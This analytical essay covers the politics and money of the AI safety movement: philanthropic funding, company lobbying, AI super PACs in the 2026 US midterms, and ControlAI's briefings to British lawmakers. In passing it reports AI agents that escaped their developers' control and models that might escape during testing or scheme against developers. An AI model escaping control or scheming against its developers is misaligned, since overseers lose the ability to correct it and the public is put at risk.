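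Moskovitz did have a stake in the industry as a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Around the same time, Matheny joined the Biden White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which he had founded. Records obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that he then recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding. Buchanan went on to help design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

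The records are less damning than that sequence suggests. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also noted that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. As the Washington Examiner acknowledges, donors often support people who already agree with them, so a grant may not have changed anyone's opinion.

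Comparing the fellows with RAND suggests that outside experts had the most influence on executive orders. The fellows worked in many of the right offices in Congress, but Congress passed no general law on AI. An executive order needs far fewer people to agree and often has to be ready within months, so officials have good reason to use a competent draft from outside. An executive order is also much easier to undo than a law. Trump revoked Biden's, and his administration later rescinded a Biden-era rule on chip exports.

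### The money

The table lists some of the largest known AI policy grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The figure for the last recipient comes from Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

| Recipient | Grants | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 |
| Technology policy fellowship | $2.9 million | 2022 |
| RAND | $16 million | 2023 |
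| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank | $11.5 million | Two years from 2025 |

These grants come to about $139 million, or roughly $20 million a year. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. The comparison is rough, because the companies lobbied on everything from taxes to privacy and most of the foundation's money paid for research, but it does not suggest that worried philanthropists outspent the industry. The philanthropists were unusual in spending so much on AI before most politicians were interested in it.

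Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it gave away more than $1 billion that year across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Its grants for technical research on AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It still funds policy work. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

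Some of the technical money reaches governments indirectly. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project at Stanford, which grew into MATS, a programme that trains around 100 researchers at a time. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and Coefficient Giving writes that they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some large companies and government institutes. When a testing body looks for people who already know how to evaluate a frontier model, the same donor may have helped to train many of the candidates. This makes it harder for a government to find staff who disagree about which risks matter most, though it doesn't make the candidates bad testers.

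Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from them personally, but some conflict remains because the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the bluntest case against these donors. He claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, and that this "propaganda money" had turned Americans against the technology (Fortune, 2025). The same article includes the defence that the money supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and realise the benefits. As evidence, Sacks cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, against 39% in the United States. But Ipsos had found almost the same gap, 78% to 35%, in a survey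 at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT and well before most Americans had heard warnings about extinction. The gap therefore probably has other causes.

### A very rich campaign group

The Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, is an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants, but its fortune came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website about advocacy groups. Politico reported the gift on 26 March 2024, a year after the letter came out, so many of the letter's first readers would not have known how rich the institute was.

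The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances*. More than half, $26.7 million, went to other charities, so it is a funder as well as a campaigner. It also spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, more than it paid its own staff. At its 2025 rate of total spending, a sum the size of Buterin's gift would last 14 years. The institute says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. It accepts no money from AI companies, which makes it unusually independent of the industry. But it doesn't need members or regular donors either, so few people outside its board could make it change course.

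The letter did not produce a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), its leaders describe the EU's AI Act as a milestone "we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work". The institute is listed in the EU's lobbying register, so its lobbying is not in doubt. It had argued for the act to cover general-purpose models, and the final text does. But ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, and it would have been difficult to leave such models out after that. The institute's claim of influence is plausible, but it would have made that claim whether or not its lobbying changed the act.

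Other campaigners have much smaller budgets and go directly to politicians. ControlAI, for example, has briefed members of Parliament. By the summer of 2026, American supporters of AI safeguards were also spending heavily on elections, and one group, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

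### An elite movement with friends in the industry

Siméon Campos, who runs a non-profit that works on AI risk, and Daniel Schiff studied these donors and organisations in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They describe an "elite-led project" that began among researchers and wealthy donors, unlike the movements for animal welfare or action on climate change.

They see dependence on a few donors as a weakness. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the movement's major donors until FTX collapsed in 2022. His fund had given $5 million to a research group whose board included Christiano. A movement with many small donors would have lost less money and less of its reputation when he turned out to be a fraudster.

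Campos and Schiff also think the movement is too close to the companies it worries about. Many people on both sides have worked together and come from the same circles. These ties have helped campaigners, whose one-sentence statement on extinction got so much attention largely because the heads of the leading companies signed it. But the ties may also discourage donors from funding anything those executives would find too hostile. The movement has also mostly failed to ally with researchers who work on bias and privacy, who seem to be more natural partners.

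Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 shows how hard it is to judge such relationships. Critics within the movement say the money helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous race. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say in how OpenAI treated safety. Karnofsky did join OpenAI's board. Both sides are arguing about what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. The same problem affects every claim that a grant changed government policy.

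### What did OpenAI and Anthropic want from government testers?

AI companies asked for government testers before any existed. In April 2023 Anthropic urged Congress to give the standards agency NIST another $15 million to measure AI systems. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 60 organisations in asking Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law.

Anthropic and OpenAI adjusted their requests when Trump returned to office. In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House to keep the US AI Safety Institute, build on its agreements with companies, and improve the government's ability to test models for threats to national security. OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with a redesigned institute in return for federal protection from state laws on the safety of frontier models.

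Companies' support for a tester that cannot block a release does little to show whether they were sincere, because they give up almost nothing by offering it. Government testers provide free expertise, some of it secret, and their involvement reassures customers. It also gives a company something to point to when legislators propose stricter rules. A company that cared only about profit could therefore support such a body as easily as one that was frightened of its own products.

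Byline Times suggested a more cynical motive, that large companies were "pulling up the drawbridge" behind them. Suppose a licence required $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay that, but a start-up with $6 million in revenue could not. This is a fair worry about licences in general, but it applies less to proposals that cover only the most capable models, since a company that can afford to train one can usually afford to test it. It hardly applies to a voluntary testing body.

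Cases where safety conflicted with the companies' interests are more useful. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it and said that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed a successor that required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 it withheld Mythos from the public, which presumably cost it a good deal of revenue.

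This is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, but it doesn't rule out self-interest. Anthropic markets itself to businesses and potential hires as the careful developer, so it gains from rules that make its rivals adopt precautions it already takes.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. It was founded partly out of concern about dangerous AI, and many of its researchers share that concern. But its president, Greg Brockman, has backed Leading the Future, a political group that Fortune (2025) compares to the cryptocurrency industry's successful campaign against its critics in Congress. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not a high-risk system in itself. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told American senators that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licence. By March 2025,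 after a government that disliked regulation had taken office, OpenAI was proposing a voluntary partnership.

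## Who opposed them, and how did the dispute reach elections?

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published a widely read essay against AI safety rules in June 2023. He wrote that licences would protect large companies from start-ups and free models, that the greatest danger was China taking the lead, and that people who feared extinction had made no testable claim. Companies, lobbyists and officials in the second Trump administration have since repeated all three arguments. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz later each gave $25 million to a group that promoted the same position in the 2026 American elections.

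### Who gains from a licence?

The charge of regulatory capture starts from the fact that a large company can easily afford a licence whose cost would put a start-up out of business. The large company may even profit from the rule.

Suppose a licence costs every AI company $20 million a year. Ten start-ups with 100,000 customers each cannot afford it and close, and their million customers move to a large company that makes $100 a year on each. The large company pays $20 million a year for its licence and gains $100 million, so it can profit by lobbying for the rule, even if what it says about safety is sincere.

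A licence might require a developer to watch for misuse or withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, could do neither because they have no control over the copies. Opponents fear that such a rule would leave universities, small companies and poorer countries dependent on a few American firms. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for this kind of regulatory capture. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so it also had a commercial interest in whether such rules passed.

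The usual reply is to exempt small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under a rule like that, the ten start-ups in the example would pay nothing and keep their customers. But the most capable open models are large enough for the rules to cover, so an exemption would not help them. For those models, the two sides face a trade-off, because the openness that helps small companies compete also prevents anyone from recalling a dangerous model.

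Supporters of regulation also point out that some of the largest companies oppose it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how political groups backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. Large companies would have little reason to fund such groups if the rules mainly helped them. But companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and then changed their position.

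The capture argument is therefore a good reason to look closely at who pays for a rule, but not to reject every rule.

### Would American rules help China?

President Trump made the argument about China most bluntly. When the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and federal legislation in September 2026, he replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*).

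National rules do not bind rivals abroad, which is the serious problem behind the slogan. If only American companies slow down, China may gain a lasting military and economic advantage, and the world may still get the same dangerous technology a little later.

How much this matters depends on how long a rule delays American companies. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind, and an American law requires 30 days of testing before each release. If the companies keep developing their next models during the tests, the American lead in released models shrinks from six months to five and then stays there. A two-year halt to training would eliminate it. The argument is much stronger against a long unilateral pause than against testing or incident reports. It is also an odd argument for Nvidia to make, since the company has fought American limits on selling its chips to China.

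### The lobby of 2024

In May 2024 Politico reported that a loose coalition was persuading Congress to worry less about advanced AI. IBM and Meta led the campaign, joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, several smaller start-ups and groups that received money from the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The same reporter had also investigated the fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, on the other side of the dispute.

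Most of the opponents had business interests at risk. IBM and Meta released open models, Nvidia sold chips to almost everyone, and Andreessen Horowitz owned stakes in start-ups. Koch's politics better explain his opposition, since he has opposed government regulation of many industries for decades.

IBM had the most constructive alternative. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Altman proposed licences for the most capable models, IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Under this approach, the same model would face strict rules when diagnosing cancer and hardly any when writing birthday poems. This works well for harms in known settings, such as hospitals or banks, but less well for a model that helps a terrorist or escapes during testing, because neither is a use a regulator could have approved beforehand.

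Ted Lieu, the Californian Democrat who co-chaired the House task force on AI, said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out and called for regulation. By the spring of 2024 he wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" before he would write a law about frontier models. His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, called licences "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic. He thought AI could do a great deal of damage, but not through an army of evil robots.

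Obernolte said this after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, so the lobbyists may well have influenced him. But he had a master's degree in AI and had doubted the case for licences before. Lieu's question was also fair, because a legislator has to write down what a company must do, and in 2024 the people warning about loss of control could offer mostly laboratory demonstrations and forecasts.

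Both men still wanted the government to understand the risks. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that in spring 2026 they introduced a bill to enact more than 20 of their task force's recommendations. The bill would also have given the American testing body, which gathers the kind of evidence Lieu had demanded, its first authorisation in law.

Lobbying kept growing in the meantime. Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose from $80,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to $1.9 million in the same quarter of 2025. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* lists $5.8 million for Meta in that 2025 quarter, $1.01 million for Anthropic and $920,000 for OpenAI. These sums cover every subject the companies lobbied on.

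### David Sacks and the "doomer industrial complex"

David Sacks's complaint about "propaganda money" was part of a wider attack in November 2025 on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports her calculation that a few donors had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce that risk. The donors included Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt called the result a top-down movement.

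Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". He said people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and added that the danger is no less real because some rich people believe in it.

Sacks was right that a few donors had funded much of the movement. But the public's fears about AI were mostly different from the donors', which suggests that the donors had not also bought public opinion.

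In November 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that the directors of the political group Innovation Council Action included executives at Sacks's venture capital firm. Sacks worried that regulation would slow American developers. He had got only a short reprieve in May, when Trump called off an order on frontier models. Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later.

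### Where the election money came from

American companies and rich individuals can spend as much as they like on elections through a super PAC, a political committee that must not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Leading the Future, the first big super PAC devoted to AI, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wanted light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws.

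Its largest donors besides Andreessen and Horowitz were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The investor Ron Conway also contributed. The group copied a method that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, attacking candidates who want regulation and rewarding friends in both parties. If the method works, attacks on a few candidates deter most other legislators from supporting regulation.

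Meta and Google backed a separate committee, California Leads, which spent $2.4 million on state legislative races in four days in spring 2026. State races are a cheap way to buy influence over AI policy because a few million dollars has a large effect on them, and California had already passed a law on frontier models while Congress had not.

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads the network. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated non-profit. Anthropic barred any use of its money on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because a donation that pays for research and salaries frees other donors' money for advertisements.

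Two smaller groups joined in the autumn. Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the safety side's donors, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

The AI industry was divided in these elections. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive funded opposing campaigns, and by June the safety side had spent nearly $28 million to its opponents' $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

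### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, was a Democratic member of New York's state assembly. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. The winner of the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to win the seat in November.

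Bores warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported Bores, described the message to legislators as "if you do come up with clear guardrails, we are going to crush you."

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | To defeat Bores | More than $8.1 million |
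| A super PAC that Michael Bloomberg backed | To elect Micah Lasher | $10 million |
| Public First | To elect Bores | About $15 million |
| Chris Larsen | To elect Bores | $3.5 million promised |

Sataua puts total outside spending at more than $40 million, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the year. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two AI networks combined, slightly less than the sums above.

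Bores lost the Democratic primary to Lasher. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported on election night that Lasher led 39% to 35% with 85% of ballots counted.

The spending totals are weak evidence that an AI regulator lost because of AI money. Public First alone spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Adding Bloomberg's and Larsen's money makes the two sides almost equal, at about $18 million each. Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, which NOTUS put in its headline, *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The race was close enough that the attacks, Nadler's support or Bloomberg's money could each have decided it.

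Leading the Future did not get a friendlier congressman either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If the aim was to frighten other legislators, the result was mixed. They saw the author of an AI law lose after $8 million of attacks, but they also saw $15 million spent defending him and a supporter of regulation take the seat. Public First, meanwhile, had spent more than anyone else and failed to elect its best-known ally.

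### Leading the Future loses momentum

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and more than 40% of it went to Bores's race. They were far more cautious afterwards. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

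Supporting a candidate who is going to win anyway can earn a group some gratitude, and it improves the group's record. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), the cryptocurrency group Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A super PAC's overall win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of its races were competitive.

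Leading the Future also had trouble with its donors. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and an associate of Conway said the investor regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin blame the group's misjudgement of the public, which had become more hostile after AI agents escaped their developers' control. The group spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Backing him may have been sensible because his seat was safe, but it was unlikely to discourage regulation.

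On election day, Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. A super PAC that wants to defeat a candidate will use whatever issue hurts that candidate most, so a win for either network is little evidence that voters agreed with its AI policy. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, by contrast, attacked candidates directly over AI.

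### What did the midterms show?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026. By some measures, it was the party's best result since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s (Hashim 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). A swing that large makes the effect of any one issue hard to see, because almost every group that had supported Republicans in close races did badly.

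The table shows four competitive races in which the AI networks spent money, using the figures that Sataua published the next morning.

| Candidate | Race | Supporter | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost to a Democrat, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Aaron Flint, Republican | Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Conceded to a Democrat, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
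| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Scott Singer, Republican | Florida, 25th District | Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Pete Ricketts, Republican | Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Beat an independent, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future's two Republicans lost and its Democrat won. In Florida, Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future but lost because it had backed the Republican. In all three races with a Democrat, the candidates' party predicted the winner better than which AI network supported them. Hashim, whose newsletter has been critical of Leading the Future, wrote that the safety groups "won big" and that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered, but both claims are too generous to the safety groups.

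If AI decided any race, it was most likely South Carolina's. Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and attacked her over the industry's money. But to produce the 4.4-point gap, the issue would have had to move at least 2.2% of voters from Graham to Andrews. In a national New York Times and Siena poll shortly before the election, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. The share was still below 1% in battleground states. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, concluded from such figures that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI.

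Election-day surveys were consistent with this. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

These polls probably understate AI's influence, since a voter who is angry about electricity bills or afraid of losing a job may blame AI and still answer "the economy". Campaigners evidently thought AI was worth talking about. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messages for almost half of the key battleground races, and technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising. One advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the American testing body, warning about human extinction. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the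 Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. I find that plausible, but nobody has measured how much this anxiety contributed.

The ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted on data centres directly, with no party labels. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But a person can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having a view on whether AI might escape human control.

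Some advocates of strict rules did win. Abdul El-Sayed, who had called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed a ban on superintelligence, won Michigan's Senate seat. Democrats already held the seat and the year strongly favored them, so his victory shows that a candidate can win with such a position, but not that the position gained him votes. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on frontier models, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. The city would have elected a Democrat in any year, so the national swing cannot explain his win. His long career in local politics may help explain it, as may the $3 million that Public First gave in October to a super PAC supporting him.

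The election's main effect may be to change what legislators fear. White argues that such super PACs get much of their influence in Congress from their reputation for winning, and Leading the Future lost the November race on which it spent the most. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that would require government testing and approval of the most powerful models. Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

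## What persuades politicians to act on existential risk?

To get governments to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, advocates have relied on private briefings, expert statements, public pressure, and demonstrations or accidents that make the danger visible. Much of the evidence that these methods work comes from the advocates themselves. A well-funded campaign can make legislators nervous about an AI bill without convincing any of them that AI might cause extinction.

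### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, started briefing British politicians in late 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that she had met more than 70 of them by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

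She estimates that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from occasionally using ChatGPT for tasks like drafting a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to study AI. Several politicians told her that they were often lobbied by technology firms about AI's benefits and were glad to hear about its risks.

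They raised a number of objections:

- **Hype.** Technology executives might be exaggerating the danger to attract investment.
- **Company boards.** One politician was sure that a board would stop an unacceptably risky system, because "that is what boards are for!"
- **Defeatism.** Governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they could hardly control something more powerful.
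- **Unimpressive products.** A staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"
- **Science fiction.** Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil before it could scheme against its developers.

None of these resembles Thorstad's objection that nobody has shown why capable AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. This is unsurprising in a 45-minute meeting with a campaigner, but it means campaigners rarely had to defend the case for existential risk against a well-informed critic.

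About one in three of the politicians García Martínez met agreed to support the campaign publicly. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that ControlAI's statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. By then ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and won over about 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support it. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so several dozen of the signatories were probably not persuaded by a briefing.

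lgonza and a co-writer compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest in recent British politics. They belong to a community that ControlAI staff founded, a conflict of interest they disclose. The speed is impressive for about three full-time advisers, but it is a measure of signatures.

### Why signatures are not votes

The statement's signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. They also assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask Britain to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. The part about extinction only reports that other people have warned of it, which nobody disputes, so a politician could sign in good conscience while thinking extinction very unlikely.

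Voting for a bill is harder than signing a statement. A bill has a cost, it names the companies or activities it will restrict, and party managers may tell members to oppose it. lgonza writes that Ted Lieu, a Californian congressman, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign. Yet in the spring of 2024 Lieu was not ready to write a law about frontier models.

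The signatories are also a small minority. About half of the 93 at Westminster sat in the House of Commons, so roughly 7% of its 650 members had signed.

A more demanding request has also found support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 11 September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Andy Burnham to back a ban on building superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, had introduced a bill proposing the ban three days earlier, under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The government declined to support the bill, and bills of this kind rarely pass without its help.

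ControlAI has mostly persuaded people who do not control the parliamentary timetable. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, by lgonza's count, while ControlAI had about one. The industry did not necessarily get what it wanted in those meetings.

### Borrowed authority

García Martínez found that her best opening with politicians was to hand over the 2023 statement on extinction with its list of signatories. The politician would read down the names and sometimes remark on a familiar one, such as Bill Gates, and the conversation could then turn to why these people were worried. If she told a politician herself that AI might wipe out humanity, she had to prove it, and she was a stranger from a campaign group.

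This is an experienced campaigner's impression, since nobody has tested the two openings on randomly assigned politicians. It is believable because people with no time to study a subject have to decide whom to trust. But the signatures of AI company heads impress some politicians and make others suspect a sales pitch. ControlAI answers that suspicion by pointing to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who risked losing millions of dollars in shares.

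People who have left the AI industry can get a hearing from politicians quickly. In September 2026 Parliament invited Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, to give evidence after he issued a stark public warning (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*). The directors of the British testing body may have had even more effect with their November letter to Burnham. They had no product to sell, and they worked for him. But they wrote after a run of alarming incidents, so any effect may not have been due to their expertise alone.

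### What do voters want?

García Martínez also brought opinion polls to her meetings. In a survey that YouGov conducted with ControlAI, 79% of people in Britain supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted to require developers to prove their systems were safe before release. ControlAI had an interest in the result because it campaigns for such rules, but polls without such a sponsor have found similar results. In a 2025 American survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 97% agreed that AI needs rules.

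Such questions are easy to say yes to because they don't mention a cost or ask people to choose between AI and other issues. Polls about priorities do ask people to choose. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports a survey in which people could name any problems. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff about what would matter to voters. The table also includes the New York Times and Siena poll from shortly before the midterm elections and a survey by the Pew Research Center (2026). The Pew survey's sample and dates come from Butler, in *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*.

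| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 4–8 December 2025 | 1,146 American adults | Which problems, up to five, should the government work on in 2026? | About 70% named an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care |
| Punchbowl News, April 2026 | Senior congressional staff | Which three issues will matter most to voters in the midterms? | Inflation and the cost of living 93%, AI or data centres 6% |
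| Pew Research Center, 6–12 July 2026 | 3,554 American adults | Which party do you agree with on AI policy? | 51% neither |
| New York Times and Siena, autumn 2026 | American voters | Which issue is most important for your vote? | Economy 22%, AI or data centres below 0.5% |

A proposal can be very popular and still give a politician little reason to spend time on it, so polls that find broad support for AI regulation can be right even if other polls find that few people vote based on AI. Suppose 80% of the 50,000 voters in a district want an AI regulator, but only 0.5% will choose a candidate because of AI. A politician who ignores the 40,000 supporters risks losing at most 250 votes, and some of those 250 voters probably want fewer rules.

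In spring 2026, jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* described AI as "rising in salience faster than any other issue". That may be true, since an issue that starts near zero can grow quickly and still be a priority for few voters. By the autumn, politicians were talking about AI much more and voters had repeatedly opposed data centres at the ballot box, but very few people still said AI would decide their vote. Poll questions that allow only one answer leave out people who rank AI third, which is one reason the 6% and the 0.5% in the table are not comparable.

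The Pew result may matter more to party strategists. If half the public agrees with neither party, either could still win those people over.

### Should advocates try to raise the issue's profile?

Campaigners might conclude that they should make AI matter more to voters. Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, warns them against it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI affects people through complicated systems, so voters often cannot tell what it has caused.
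2. When AI becomes a major issue, politicians will attach it to grievances they already campaign on, such as unemployment or the power of big companies.
3. Support for a policy will then depend on the public mood about those grievances more than on the policy's merits.
4. Rules for frontier models have to be precise to do any good, so a wave of public feeling is likely to produce bad ones.

Leicht accepts that public attention is effective at blocking policies. He points to the campaigns against moratoriums on AI regulation, which united Nashville artists with people who feared extinction, two groups that needed to agree only on opposing the moratoriums. The coalition began to divide once it had to say what it wanted instead. He would rather have safety advocates and companies settle frontier rules quietly, before the public takes an interest. He admits that this would delay the public's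 say, an objection that troubles him.

Alexander McCoy, a political organiser who has worked on several left-wing campaigns, thinks that approach avoids politics. He told Celia Ford, for Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the organised groups that get involved will shape the result. On his website, he describes his position as "yes and", meaning that governments can deal with workplace surveillance and other present harms without neglecting frontier models. He also sells campaign advice on the politics of AI, so a larger movement would benefit his business.

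Ford argues that the safety movement is too small and too unlike the public to win alone. She describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men. She also cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. If she is right, the people who care most about extinction need allies who care about jobs, children or data centres.

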